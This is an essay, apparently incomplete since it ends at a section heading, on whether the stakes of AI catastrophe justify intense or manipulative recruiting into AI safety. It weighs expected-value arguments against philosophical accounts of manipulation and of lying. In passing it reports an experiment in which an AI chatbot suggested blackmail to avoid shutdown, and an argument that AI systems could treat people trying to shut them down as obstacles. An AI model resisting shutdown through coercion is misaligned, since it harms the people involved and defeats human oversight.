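# Do the stakes of AI catastrophe justify high-intensity recruiting?

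## What high-intensity recruiting means in AI safety

AI safety is research, policy and related work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including human extinction. Its organisations put much effort into field-building, which means recruiting and training people and building the organisations they work in. Some funders call this capacity-building. Many recruits have come through effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the most effective ways of doing good. Most field-building is ordinary work such as running online courses and job boards and giving career advice. High-intensity recruiting is the part that uses unusual effort, money, urgency, immersion or social pressure to change someone's career. People in the field have argued for years about how much of it the danger justifies.

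These recruiters fear that people will build AI systems smarter than themselves and lose control of them, and that the systems will then destroy humanity. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* traces the idea to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the online forum LessWrong. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a capable system pursuing an objective could treat people as obstacles if they tried to limit its resources or shut it down. He puts the chance of extinction in less than a decade above 50%, which International Business Times UK's *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years* describes as a personal assessment, not a scientific consensus. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a 10–25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic,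 wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Entrepreneur's *The Anthropic Researcher Who Quit Over AI Fears Isn't the Only One* (2026). However, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the species. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, cites security experts who think the incidents so far call for tighter oversight, not panic. Still, someone who believes there is even a 10% risk has an obvious reason to change careers and to want others to do the same.

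### How the recruiting grew

Recruiting surged in 2021 and 2022, largely through student groups and workshops. The funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for much of it. Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), a reprint of a Washington Post article, counted AI safety groups on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe, all founded within a year and a half. It also described a fellowship that paid undergraduate organisers as much as $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 a year for their groups' expenses. The groups seem to have influenced careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) reports a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, in which a quarter named a university group among the four biggest influences on their careers. Bergal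 warns that the answers may be skewed. She makes grants at Coefficient Giving, which ran the survey and found some respondents through organisations it funds.

Criticism followed quickly, some of it from people who knew the groups well. *Bad omens in current community building* (Hawking, 2022) described organisers who read from scripts when introducing students to EA and kept records of their conversations with students without asking them. One organiser admitted that if a series of moves would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play them. James, from the Global Challenges Project, which runs workshops for students, thanked Hawking and agreed that movement-building needed hard thought. The following year, a former president of Columbia University's EA group argued in *University EA groups need fixing* (2023) that retreats can be manipulative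 and that student organisers earned far too much. But in *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, an Open Philanthropy employee told the newspaper that the funder was very excited by the work of the groups and organisers it had supported.

Before 2023, many more people came to AI safety through EA, according to Bergal; newcomers now more commonly encounter it directly. Kairos (2026), an organisation founded in 2024 to bring talent into the field, runs a good part of the current pipeline. It supports university AI safety groups and runs SPAR, a remote research programme that drew 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. It has also taken over the Global Challenges Project, and expected to hold six in-person workshops of about 30 people each between June and November 2026. Kairos considers short workshops the best way it knows to get people who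 have already heard of AI safety to move into it full-time. Some take large risks to do so; Kairos mentions students dropping out of university and professionals leaving well-paid jobs. Practice looks better than it did on one of Hawking's complaints, because the candidate database that Kairos is now piloting with other organisations lets people see what it holds on them and opt out.

Funders are spending heavily to enlarge a field that is still small. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from a careers-advice organisation, counts a few dozen people working full-time on the risks of advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025, mostly with AI in mind, and the funder has since committed $50 million to Kairos over two years. Kairos and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, estimate that programmes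 will train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026, plus around 300 fellows for other kinds of work. If the field had just over a thousand people in 2025, the 2026 fellows would outnumber it. But 80,000 Hours also says that nearly 1,000 former students of a single course provider, BlueDot Impact, now have full-time AI safety roles, which would be almost the whole field. The count is therefore probably low, or some counts define the field more loosely.

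### A ladder of tactics

High-intensity recruiting can mean anything from buying advertisements to lying, so it helps to rank the tactics from those that draw the fewest objections to those that draw the most.

1. Wide advertising. ControlAI, a British non-profit, pays YouTube creators to make videos about AI risk, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that one such collaboration drew 1.6 million views. Few viewers will change jobs, but many people first hear of the field this way.

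2. Direct headhunting. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* (2026) urges the field to pick out mid-career professionals by their track record and approach them, instead of waiting for them to apply.

3. Paid travel and stipends. Anthropic's four-month fellowship pays $3,850 a week in the United States, according to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* (2026), and adds roughly $15,000 a month for computing.

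4. Appeals to urgency. In spring 2023 Gabriel Mukobi, who had helped found Stanford's AI safety group, emailed student lists to warn that rapid advances in AI were leaving safety behind. He linked single words of the message to recent articles, posts and videos about the danger.

5. Immersive retreats. In 2022 a workshop on AI risk called Icecone brought promising people together, some from as far away as Australia. Aric Floyd, who now presents videos about AI, told Bergal that the resources spent on each attendee were "kind of absurd", and that he took the expense as a sign that it was worth his while in particular to think about the problem. He left "pretty bought in".

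6. Social pressure. The former Columbia president recalls in *University EA groups need fixing* that people at a retreat and at later events rewarded him socially for saying that he cared about AI safety. Once he no longer gave it priority, they expected him to explain himself.

7. Selective presentation of the arguments. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* advises organisers of introductory workshops to leave out the field's internal debates, on the ground that a participant who goes home motivated will learn about them later.

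8. Outright deception. An invented case will do here: a recruiter tells a student that AI researchers agree on a 50% chance of extinction, knowing that they agree on nothing of the kind.

The order is rough, and how strongly a method is used matters as much as where it ranks. A stipend that lets someone without savings take three months off work removes an obstacle, but a very large one paid to a 19-year-old for running a club may give them a reason not to look too closely at what the club teaches. Social pressure can be as mild as the wish to keep up with friends. It can also be hard to see from outside, and the evidence for it is mostly anecdotal. A commenter on Bergal's essay claims to have met dozens of people who seemed to be under pressure to work on AI whatever their skills or interests, while another replied that Kairos words some of its decision emails to point people towards other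 options when their strengths may lie elsewhere.

### Intensity and manipulation

The ladder mixes intensity and manipulation, which need separating because either can occur without the other. Intensity is how much money, time and effort a recruiter spends on changing someone's career, and how much of that person's attention the recruiter takes up. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it. Philosophers disagree about the exact definition of manipulation, but this one is good enough to sort most cases.

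Manipulation can take very little effort. Suppose a student tells a friend in passing that all the clever people in their year have already switched to AI safety, knowing that this is false. The remark takes ten seconds and exploits the friend's fear of being left behind. Real cases are less clear-cut. In September 2022, Mukobi advertised a for-credit seminar on AI safety with little more than an email to Stanford's student lists and an offer of free bubble tea for anyone who came to a half-hour introduction. Anchorage Daily News reported that the email contrasted a world without disease or poverty with human extinction, and did not mention EA or longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now). The omission could be seen as a sensible way to keep the email short, since the seminar was about AI. But a student deciding whether to get involved in a movement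 would arguably want to know that there was one.

A YouTube title illustrates the same point at a larger scale. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which one of Anthropic's chatbots suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped. Spartz told content creators at an event covered by The Philadelphia Inquirer that he then replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. Changing one word took no effort. Whether it misled anyone depends on how well the detail supports the word, not on how many views the video got.

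Praxis, a weekend event in Berkeley in August 2026, shows that high-intensity recruiting need not involve manipulation. Its organisers, Chanden Climaco and Saul Munn, used competition results to find the best debaters of recent years and invited them directly, with no application process. Forty debaters were due to attend, 20 of them national champions. They received advance reading, including *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, and then had two days of talks and discussions with people from the field. Afterwards the organisers helped those who were interested with applications and pointed them to specific ways into the field. In *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026), Climaco openly said the aim was for the debaters to learn about the cause and, with luck, be convinced.

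That is a lot of effort for each possible recruit, and none of it has to bypass anyone's judgement. Guests who read in advance have time to look for objections, and champion debaters are better able than most people to press them. Still, I would hesitate to call the event a proven case of clean recruiting.

Praxis stated its aim on the EA Forum, a site for people who already know the movement, so it matters whether the invitations were as plain. It also matters how the speakers handled disagreement. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* presents Praxis as a model for recruiting mathematicians, physicists and others, and advises skipping the internal debates at events of this type. An event that followed this advice could have the same guests, budget and timetable but leave people believing the field is more united than it is. One commenter on the proposal doubted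 that newcomers would make up for the missing debates on their own, since most people need help to see a problem in another way.

### The question

The dispute is over which recruiting tactics, if any, the stakes of AI catastrophe justify that ordinary stakes would not. Advertising, headhunting and stipends hardly need such a justification, since banks headhunt and universities pay stipends without appealing to extinction. The stakes matter more for intense tactics, such as isolating students for days, making their friendships depend on agreement or hiding the best objections. A recruiter for a food bank would have no excuse for doing these things.

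Appeals to urgency are unusual because whether they are manipulative depends partly on the facts about AI, especially on timelines, the estimates of how long it will be until AI can do most of what humans can do. If timelines are short, "decide soon" may be accurate advice, provided the recruiter also says how uncertain the estimates are. If timelines are long, it rushes someone for no good reason. A recruiter can cite the danger to inform a person or as an excuse for not informing them, and only the second use needs a special justification.

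A commenter on the same proposal argued that someone who expects AI systems to start improving themselves very soon has a reason to accept long-term damage to the community in exchange for short-term gains. The commenter thought this could even be the right decision, but that the field should make it consciously. Others would reject the trade-off. Some believe that manipulating recruits wrongs them however much is at stake, and some believe that honest recruiting works better even if only results matter.

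## The argument that the stakes justify recruiting hard

A neighbour who hammers on your door at three in the morning because the building is on fire has done nothing wrong. The same hammering to sell you a raffle ticket would be outrageous. The argument for recruiting hard applies this thought to AI. No single writer makes the whole of it, but several make parts of it, and together they come to this:

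1. An AI catastrophe would be immensely bad.
2. Skilled people working on AI safety make one less likely.
3. Ability varies so much that a few recruits can matter a great deal.
4. AI companies compete for the same people and can pay them far more.
5. There may be little time left.
6. So recruiters may use effort and pressure that would be excessive for an ordinary cause.

Even if the first five claims are all true, the conclusion could still be false. They support getting more able people into the field soon, which a recruiter might do with good courses and generous stipends. Justifying pressure requires two more claims. The first is that pressure brings in people whom good information would not. The second is the moral claim that nothing we owe the recruit rules out pressure. Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, can accept this moral claim, but many other people reject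 it.

### How bad a catastrophe would be

The usual starting point is Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. He estimates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, it could hold at least 10^16 (ten million billion) future lives of normal length. He then calculates the expected value of reducing the risk, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. He finds that cutting the risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million lives. He regards 10^16 as his most conservative figure because it leaves out space travel and minds that run on computers.

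Bostrom explicitly assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts the same whether the person exists already or will exist in a million years only if we act in a certain way. Someone who thinks we owe little to people who may never be born will get a far smaller number.

Even someone who accepts those assumptions may not get such a large number. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that if the risk of extinction is high and stays high, surviving this century is worth less than it seems, because humanity will probably die out from another cause before long. In his *Summary* of Thorstad's paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, Riley Harris points out that this oddly makes the case for reducing existential risk stronger when the risk is lower. A blog post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre gives a formula for one version of the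 model. Let r be the chance of extinction in each century and v the value of this one, and suppose that later centuries are worth 2v, 3v and so on. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth fv/r. At a risk of 20% per century, removing all of this century's risk is worth 5v, which is a lot but far less than 10^16 lives.

The formula assumes that r never falls. Someone who thinks most of the danger lies in the next few decades, and that humanity will be much safer afterward, can still accept most of Bostrom's total. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* raises a different objection, which is that many other projects rival reducing existential risk in expected value, even for people who give overwhelming weight to the far future.

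A recruiter can also make the argument without appealing to the far future. About 8 billion people are alive now, and reducing the chance that they all die by one in a million saves 8,000 of them in expectation. That number does not depend on any view about unborn people or on how long humanity will last, so it is a much safer basis for the argument than Bostrom's.

Bostrom suggests that people acting for humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. He calls this rule "maxipok" and says it is at best a rule of thumb, since there are clearly other moral ends. He does not treat his own figure as justifying every means of preventing catastrophe. He offers the rule as an aid to setting priorities, which is a different matter from deciding how to treat the people one asks for help.

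### What one more person is worth

The size of the danger matters to a recruiter only if recruits can reduce it. The post *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* estimates how much an extra career would help, using models its author calls "extremely naive and simple". It measures the benefit in microdooms, each a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. One model assumes that every newcomer contributes equally and that enlarging the field from 350 people to 10,000 would cut the risk by ten percentage points. An extra career then averts about 10 microdooms. Another model assumes that each newcomer adds less than the one before and that a workforce of 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 points. In that model, an extra career averts 49 microdooms.

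These figures are dated because the field has grown. The same curve gives only about 17 microdooms for an extra career in a field of 1,000. The inputs are also guesses, and one commenter pointed out that other people would have done some of the research anyway and that most research has little lasting effect. Still, the argument can work with much smaller figures. A tenth of the lower figure of 10 microdooms is one microdoom, which is equivalent in expectation to saving 8,000 people now alive.

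Recruits might also make a catastrophe more likely, which is a more serious worry. A commenter on Bergal's essay, *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, suggested that efforts to interest people in extinction risk had, loosely speaking, led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The commenter thought that if those companies count as results of recruiting, recruiting has probably done strong net harm so far. Others replied that anyone who blames recruiting for the companies must also credit it with the wider movement that worries about catastrophe, without which the world would be less prepared.

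Recent career figures are more encouraging. A commenter from MATS, a large research training programme, reported that eight former participants work in safety for every one whose job makes AI more capable. The commenter guessed that one new safety researcher might offset as many as a hundred new researchers who make AI more capable. Even if each offsets only one, the programme helps safety much more than it harms it.

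### Rare ability, high pay and little time

*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* also considers a case where 10% of the people in the field account for 90% of its impact. In that case, the median person averts 31 microdooms and someone at the 90th percentile averts 269. 80,000 Hours likewise describes talent as often "heavy-tailed", meaning that top performers produce far more than their peers. If that is right, a recruiter who meets a top performer has reason to put in much more effort than they would for the average newcomer.

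Hawking, who criticised zealous recruiting in student groups, accepts part of this argument. He thinks one person who actually works on AI safety is worth more than a hundred machine-learning researchers who find it important but not important enough to change careers. In other fields, such as government policy, he is unsure whether one committed person is worth more than a hundred mildly interested ones. His view gives AI safety recruiters a reason to push for full commitment that recruiters in other fields may lack.

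But the same skew weakens the case for pushing everyone. Half the people in the model avert 31 microdooms or fewer, and a recruiter at a student retreat may have no idea who will be exceptional.

Exceptional people also have other offers. 80,000 Hours points out that AI companies can pay employees millions of dollars to speed up progress, and that AI safety groups cannot match this. A recruiter who cannot compete on salary has to offer something else, most obviously a sense of mission, a circle of friends and the approval of impressive people. However, 80,000 Hours concludes only that the field needs compelling arguments and excellent people to deliver them. It also thinks that if Anthropic sold shares to the public, donations to AI safety could surge, which would let organisations hire more people. Spending some of that money on salaries would narrow the pay gap but hardly close it.

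If time is short, a reason to recruit is also a reason to recruit quickly. Matt Wage made an early version of this argument, about altruism in general, in 80,000 Hours' *The haste consideration* (2012). In his example, you could spend the next two years persuading one person to devote their life to doing good, then do nothing more, or you could idle for two years and do good for the rest of your life. If the recruit is at least as effective as you, as Wage assumes, the first option does at least as much good as the second. Two years of recruiting now are therefore worth at least as much as everything you would do afterwards, and Wage inferred that resources for improving the world are "vastly more valuable" if you have them sooner.

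Nine years later, *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* claimed that nobody in EA seemed to believe this any more. The movement had grown by more than 50% a year around 2010 but by only about 10% a year from 2018 to 2020, so early recruiting had mostly helped EA reach the same size sooner. Recruiting also gets harder over time, because your best friends are the easiest to win over and strangers the hardest. The author had sometimes advised students not to spend too long on it, and thought that one month of full-time work might be best for some of them.

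Part of Wage's argument still holds if AI timelines are short. Reaching full size a few years early hardly matters to a movement with centuries ahead of it, but it could matter enormously if the important decisions about AI come within five years.

Short timelines also create a difficulty, since recruits need time to become useful. One commenter on Bergal's essay, whose own timelines pointed to 2028, guessed that perhaps half of those who take up AI safety in the next year will always lag behind AI systems in research ability. Another had often seen people, even university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved, and worried mainly about outreach to high schools. A recruiter who expects very fast progress thus has much more reason to hurry an experienced engineer or policy adviser than a first-year student who needs three years of training.

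### The multiplier argument

The multiplier argument is that bringing another able person into the work does more good than doing the work oneself. Bergal begins with what she calls the naive case for it. You could spend a little time on direct work, such as research or policy, or spend the same time getting an equally talented friend into direct work for life. The second option almost doubles your lifetime impact, because two people then spend their careers on the problem.

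She says that the argument depends on how good your own direct work would have been and on how easy it is to convince people as talented as you. Most of her evidence concerns the second point. She thinks that simple, deliberate efforts to influence people's career choices make a large and fairly predictable difference, although one might expect those choices to be too random to influence on purpose. She concludes that many of the marginal hires at organisations such as METR, Redwood Research and Anthropic's safety teams could help start field-building organisations, and would have more impact if they did. She admits that she has no rigorous way of comparing the two kinds of work.

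Matt Putz calculates that if a career lasts 40 years, a year of full-time recruiting breaks even with a 1 in 40 chance of attracting one young person as good as the recruiter. He allows that this may be too optimistic and that the true figure may be nearer 1 in 10, which he still considers achievable. He invited others to criticize the calculation and said he had some objections himself.

One objection is that the result depends heavily on counting 40 years of work. If work on AI safety can make a difference for only five more years, a year of recruiting yields at most four years of someone else's work, so the break-even chance rises from 1 in 40 to 1 in 4. A short deadline may make each remaining year more valuable, but that includes the year the recruiter gives up. Someone who assumes both a 40-year multiplier and a five-year deadline is counting decades of work that they themselves expect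 to come too late.

It also matters whether recruits change their minds when the evidence changes. *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* complained that EA members' habits had become fixed, so that many objected when the movement's leaders moved on to causes the leaders considered more important. A commenter answered with an example in which a year of recruiting produces two years of other people's work, and you later discover a cause ten times as good as your old one. If only a quarter of the recruits' effort moves with you, you get six months of work on the new cause, which is worth five years on the old one, far more than the year you gave up. The reply accepted the point but still judged recruiting a bad way to deal with uncertainty, partly because it takes time you could spend thinking.

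According to the multiplier argument, every increase in the chance that somebody joins has value. A recruiter can use that value to justify pressuring people, though the argument doesn't require pressure.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that one more AI safety researcher lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million, which saves 8,000 lives in expectation. The organisers of a retreat pressure a student, perhaps by getting new friends to make their expectations clear, and this raises the student's chance of becoming that researcher by 2 percentage points. The pressure then saves 2% of 8,000 lives, or 160, in expectation.

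The 160 lives, which can make objecting to an uncomfortable weekend look petty, are an average over many attempts. The organisers would have to pressure about 50 students to gain one researcher, and the other 49 would go through the same discomfort without changing careers because of it. The figure also makes no deduction for recruits who soon leave or for people whom the pressure drives away.

The calculation justifies spending money more easily than it justifies pressure. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses $5,000 as the rough cost of saving a life through the best global health charities, so 160 lives are worth $800,000. If a year's salary or a good mentor would raise the student's chance by the same 2 points for less than that, the organisers don't need pressure unless it still adds something after they have tried the honest methods.

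This reasoning has no obvious stopping point. If we replace the 8 billion lives with Bostrom's 10^16 future lives, the same 2 points are worth 200 million lives. I cannot think of anything an organiser might do to a student, including outright lying, that the calculation would then clearly rule out. Some people will accept this, while others will conclude that such calculations should not settle how we treat people. We cannot use the arithmetic to decide whether large enough stakes override a side-constraint, meaning a moral limit that holds even when breaking it would do more good.

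### Evidence that recruiting changes careers

The example depends on recruiters being able to change what people do with their lives, and they probably can. In Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, a quarter of respondents listed a university group among their four main influences, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20% and EA's conferences with 12%. Respondents wrote their own answers, and some named a partner or their own curiosity, but 60% named a programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding.

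Besides the skewed sample, Bergal warns that respondents who knew who was asking may have had the funder's programmes in mind. The answers mostly reflect what happened between 2020 and 2022. The team surveyed people who had entered the field or looked likely to, so the answers cannot show how many others attended the same groups and carried on as before. Respondents who named an influence might also have done the same work without it. The figure of over 60% that 80,000 Hours cites comes from Coefficient Giving's surveying, so it is not separate evidence.

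80,000 Hours tries to estimate how much difference BlueDot Impact's courses made. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work in the field, though many might have got there anyway. 80,000 Hours therefore assumes that the courses made each of them only about 10% more likely to join, and credits BlueDot with the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. BlueDot's seven staff could hardly have matched that by taking research jobs themselves.

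80,000 Hours concedes that a fuller count would include future recruits, people who later leave the field and the work of non-staff course facilitators, but it still considers 100 a reasonable approximation. However, the 10% is an assumption, and the estimate is proportional to it. At 1%, BlueDot would have produced about ten careers, not many more than the seven its own staff could have had in direct work.

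Neither the survey nor the BlueDot estimate separates the effect of pressure from the effect of information. A student who names a university group may be thinking of the reading list, an introduction to a researcher or the fear of disappointing friends. BlueDot's courses are largely online, so an uncomfortable participant can easily leave. If they have produced 100 careers, that suggests recruiting can work with little pressure. The survey offers some support for this too, because some respondents named written work, which can alarm or mislead readers but cannot make their friendships depend on agreeing with it. Eleven percent named the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, and smaller numbers named other authors.

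Bergal's own speculation gives more support to intense methods. She thinks in-person events often lead people to seriously consider a career change that they had considered only abstractly online. Meeting people who do the work could have this effect by showing that the jobs are real, or by making it embarrassing to walk away. To find out which, recruiters would have to randomly assign similar people to hear the same arguments with or without the pressure, then check some years later who was doing useful work. Neither Bergal nor 80,000 Hours reports such a trial, so the 2 percentage points in the example are not based on any measurement.

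### How far its defenders go

People who publicly defend more recruiting claim much less than the argument would justify. Bergal wants more field-building and more talented people doing it, but she says it can do harm by misrepresenting key ideas to broad audiences and alienating people who would otherwise have been sympathetic. She expects most efforts to do good when "thoughtful, high-context individuals" carry them out, which falls short of endorsing any method that gets results.

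80,000 Hours says that field-building usually just prompts people to think more carefully about their careers and helps them understand their options, without forcing them down a particular path. It adds that people tend to notice when advice doesn't suit them. It gives no figures for either claim, and both may be too optimistic. Still, it is defending recruiting that leaves people's judgement intact.

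Some supporters are blunter. One commenter on Bergal's essay wrote that "we're in an emergency" and that a lot of people, though not everyone, should drop what they are doing. The appeal is intense, but it is made openly, and a reader can disagree with it.

Peter Park, a behavioural scientist, made a much more ambitious proposal. He wanted to recruit every researcher who works on making AI more capable into AI safety, until someone worked out how to make advanced AI safe. He would do this mainly through one-to-one conversations. He called for research on practical persuasion, including randomised trials of ways to enlarge the field, and for marketing specialists to make AI safety prestigious. He thought wining and dining researchers might also help, as far as effective altruists felt comfortable with it.

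This is persuasion on a very large scale, but Park did not propose to deceive anyone. A collaborator mainly wanted a document with the best arguments and advice for the conversations, such as being kind. Even so, someone warned in a detailed reply that researchers might find an organised effort to convert them "weird or even ethically objectionable". The research Park wanted could help both honest and dishonest recruiters, because a trial that measures only how many people switch careers does not show whether they switched for good reasons.

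The frankest statement of the manipulative version comes from a student organiser quoted by a critic, Hawking. The organiser would "kind of want to" play any moves that would convert an undergraduate. Because the organiser is anonymous, the moves are hypothetical and the wish is half-hearted, the remark is thin evidence of what recruiters do, but it is better evidence of how the stakes can tempt them. Anyone who believes that one more researcher is worth thousands of lives could be expected to feel some temptation.

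Critics attribute the manipulative version of the argument to recruiters more often than recruiters defend it in print. The closest thing to a published defense is the advice to leave the field's internal debates out of workshops, and even that came with an excuse. The lack of open defenders is weak evidence of what happens at retreats, because publishing a plan to manipulate students would warn them. But it means hardly anyone has had to explain in public why the stakes justify pressure, and not just more money and better arguments.

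## The objection that manipulation wrongs the recruit whatever the stakes

A student at a workshop on AI risk may be deciding how to spend forty years of working life. People who object to manipulative recruiting argue that the decision is hers to make because she will have to live with it. In their view, organisers who settle it by getting around her judgement have used her as a tool, however important the cause. Similarly, someone who falsely tells a neighbour that his flat is burning, to get him to help with a bigger fire down the road, has still tricked him.

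Manipulation may always wrong the recruit, leaving him with a fair complaint even if the recruiter had no better option, but high enough stakes might still justify it. Robert Noggle, in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy survey *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), says that few philosophers think manipulation is always immoral. He gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Most people would say the interrogator did the right thing. But the example makes manipulation look better than it would if the target were a student at a recruiting workshop, because the terrorist planted the bomb and the student has done nothing wrong.

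Several philosophers in Noggle's survey say manipulation is wrong because it treats a person as a thing. Claudia Mills writes that manipulators see reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason suits them as well as a good one if it moves the person. Massimo Renzo thinks that manipulators leave their target's ability to reason intact and turn it against her. His account fits recruiting well, because a recruiter can use a student's guilt to recruit them only if the student cares about doing right.

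Others doubt that manipulation is a special kind of wrong. Sarah Buss argues that it leaves people free to choose, and that we welcome much of it, as in courtship. But although a manipulated recruit did choose to join, choosing on false information makes her less able to get what she wants from her career. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. If so, the objector has to name the right. A plausible one is the right not to be deceived about something you are staking your career on, though that would cover deception better than pressure.

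### Frightening talks, crowded retreats and missing objections

Recruiters do almost nothing that literally bypasses a person's judgement, as hypnosis would. Philosophers' more exact accounts of manipulation are more useful for judging recruitment, though they sometimes lead to different conclusions.

In 1996 Noggle proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these standards. Anne Barnhill adds that the person must fall short in ways that are typically or probably against that person's interests. Moti Gorin focuses instead on the process, defining manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, even if the target's reasoning works normally.

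Suppose a speaker gives a talk on AI risk, says nothing false and leaves the audience badly frightened. On Noggle's account, this is not manipulative as long as the fear fits the danger. People do not usually call graphic warnings about smoking manipulative, even when smokers learn nothing new from them. The fit is harder to judge for AI, because people who have studied it disagree enormously about how much fear is appropriate. Gorin would ask why the speaker chose her material. If she would have kept her most alarming slide even after learning that the evidence for it was weak, because it gets people to sign up, then she isn't tracking reasons, and the slide is true only by luck. On Barnhill's account, even a speaker who causes too much fear might not be manipulating anyone if the fear tends to serve the listeners' interests. It probably doesn't if it leads them to give up careers that suit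 them.

A retreat might run from breakfast until midnight, with the organisers asking for career commitments on Sunday afternoon, before anyone has had time to check what they were told. If everything the organisers said is true, the retreat is hard to fault on Noggle's 1996 account, except perhaps because the timetable keeps students thinking about the danger when they should be thinking about whether they would be good at the work. In a 2025 book, he treats manipulation as causing a mistake, and he counts weak-willed choices as mistakes. A tired student who thinks she ought to wait a week but signs anyway makes this kind of mistake. Many such cases also count as manipulation on Barnhill's account, since committing to a career without checking the claims behind it is usually bad for the person who does it.

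On Gorin's account, the organisers are most clearly at fault if they filled the timetable to stop people checking. They are not at fault if they filled it because the venue was expensive, since they didn't mean to prevent checking. This looks too lenient. Marcia Baron argues that someone can manipulate by aiming to get her way and being reckless about how, and Michael Klenk thinks it is enough to disregard whether a method shows people real reasons. Their views matter here because few organisers plan to manipulate students, but many more could fail to ask what a crowded weekend does to people's judgement.

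A curriculum that omits known objections is harder to judge, because every curriculum omits something. According to both Noggle and Gorin, an organiser manipulates students if she leaves out objections she thinks are strong to make the students more confident than the evidence warrants. Barnhill would agree if the misplaced confidence is likely to be against the students' interests. But an organiser who sincerely considers the objections worthless believes that confident students are right.

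Philosophers disagree about whether a recruiter who believes in her cause manipulates people by giving them a one-sided reading list. On Noggle's 1996 account, as on Mills's, whether influence is manipulative depends on what the influencer considers faulty. Jason Hanna thinks it depends on what is actually faulty, and Barnhill finds that people use the word "manipulation" both ways. If the influencer's own opinion decides, a recruiter who is convinced enough can hardly manipulate anyone with such a list. That would excuse the people most likely to write one, which is a good reason to prefer an account like Klenk's.

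### Could a recruiter announce the method?

The philosopher Sissela Bok has a test that avoids some of these disputes. *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life* gives her definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive. A one-sided reading list can deceive without containing any lies in this sense. According to WWURA's *Lying*, a review of her best-known book, Bok holds that deceit robs people of the power to make an informed choice, and a one-sided list can do the same.

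In *Lying* (1999), Bok proposes a test of publicity. Anyone tempted to lie should first look for a truthful alternative, then weigh the moral reasons on each side. Finally, they should ask whether they could justify the lie to a public of reasonable people, including people in the position of those they want to deceive. Consulting only their own conscience is not enough, because liars tend to exaggerate the good their lies will do and overlook the harm.

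A recruiter can apply a rough version of the test by imagining that she tells the recruits what she is doing. She would lose nothing by saying, "This talk is frightening because I think the situation is frightening." If she said, "We filled the timetable so that you wouldn't look anything up," the recruits would immediately start looking things up. If she said, "We left out the best objections because people who hear them sign up less often," they would go and find the objections, and the curriculum would lose its effect. The last two methods work only while the recruits don't know about them.

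The advice to leave the field's internal debates out of introductory workshops shows why it matters who hears the announcement. The advice is public in the sense that it was published, but its readers were mostly people who might run workshops, not the people who would attend them. An organiser could easily make the same omission honest by telling participants that the workshop skips some serious disagreements and giving them a list of the best critics. Organisers who think this would spoil the workshop should consider whether it depends on participants not knowing about those disagreements.

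Disclosing a method does not always make it acceptable. Nagging and peer pressure work even on people who recognise them. A student who hears "your new friends here will be disappointed if you go into banking" knows she is being pressured and may give in anyway. Accounts that define manipulation as hidden influence have trouble with such cases. Bok's full test handles them better because it requires a justification that reasonable people would accept, and they might well reject the justification for this kind of pressure. They might accept other kinds in advance. People sign up for gruelling military courses and silent meditation retreats, and someone could likewise agree to an exhausting weekend on AI risk, provided the organisers described it accurately and let people leave.

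According to EBSCO's summary of the book, Bok agrees that some circumstances might warrant a lie. The usual example is a would-be murderer who asks where his victim has gone. In her chapter on lies in a crisis, she finds the case for lying strongest when a life is in immediate danger and there is no time to find another way out. She is more wary of lying in long-lasting dangers, because it can become a habit and people can stretch the word "crisis" to cover whatever they fear.

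Recruiting for AI safety is much more like the second kind of case. Someone who lies to the murderer at the door lies once. A recruiter who thinks the next decade is one long emergency has a reason to deceive every promising student she meets, and those students, unlike the murderer, threaten no one. According to EBSCO's summary, Bok also distrusts a simple weighing of consequences because they get harder to compare as acts get more complex. The result of telling the murderer the truth is much easier to foresee than what one more AI safety researcher will do.

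### When stakes override a constraint

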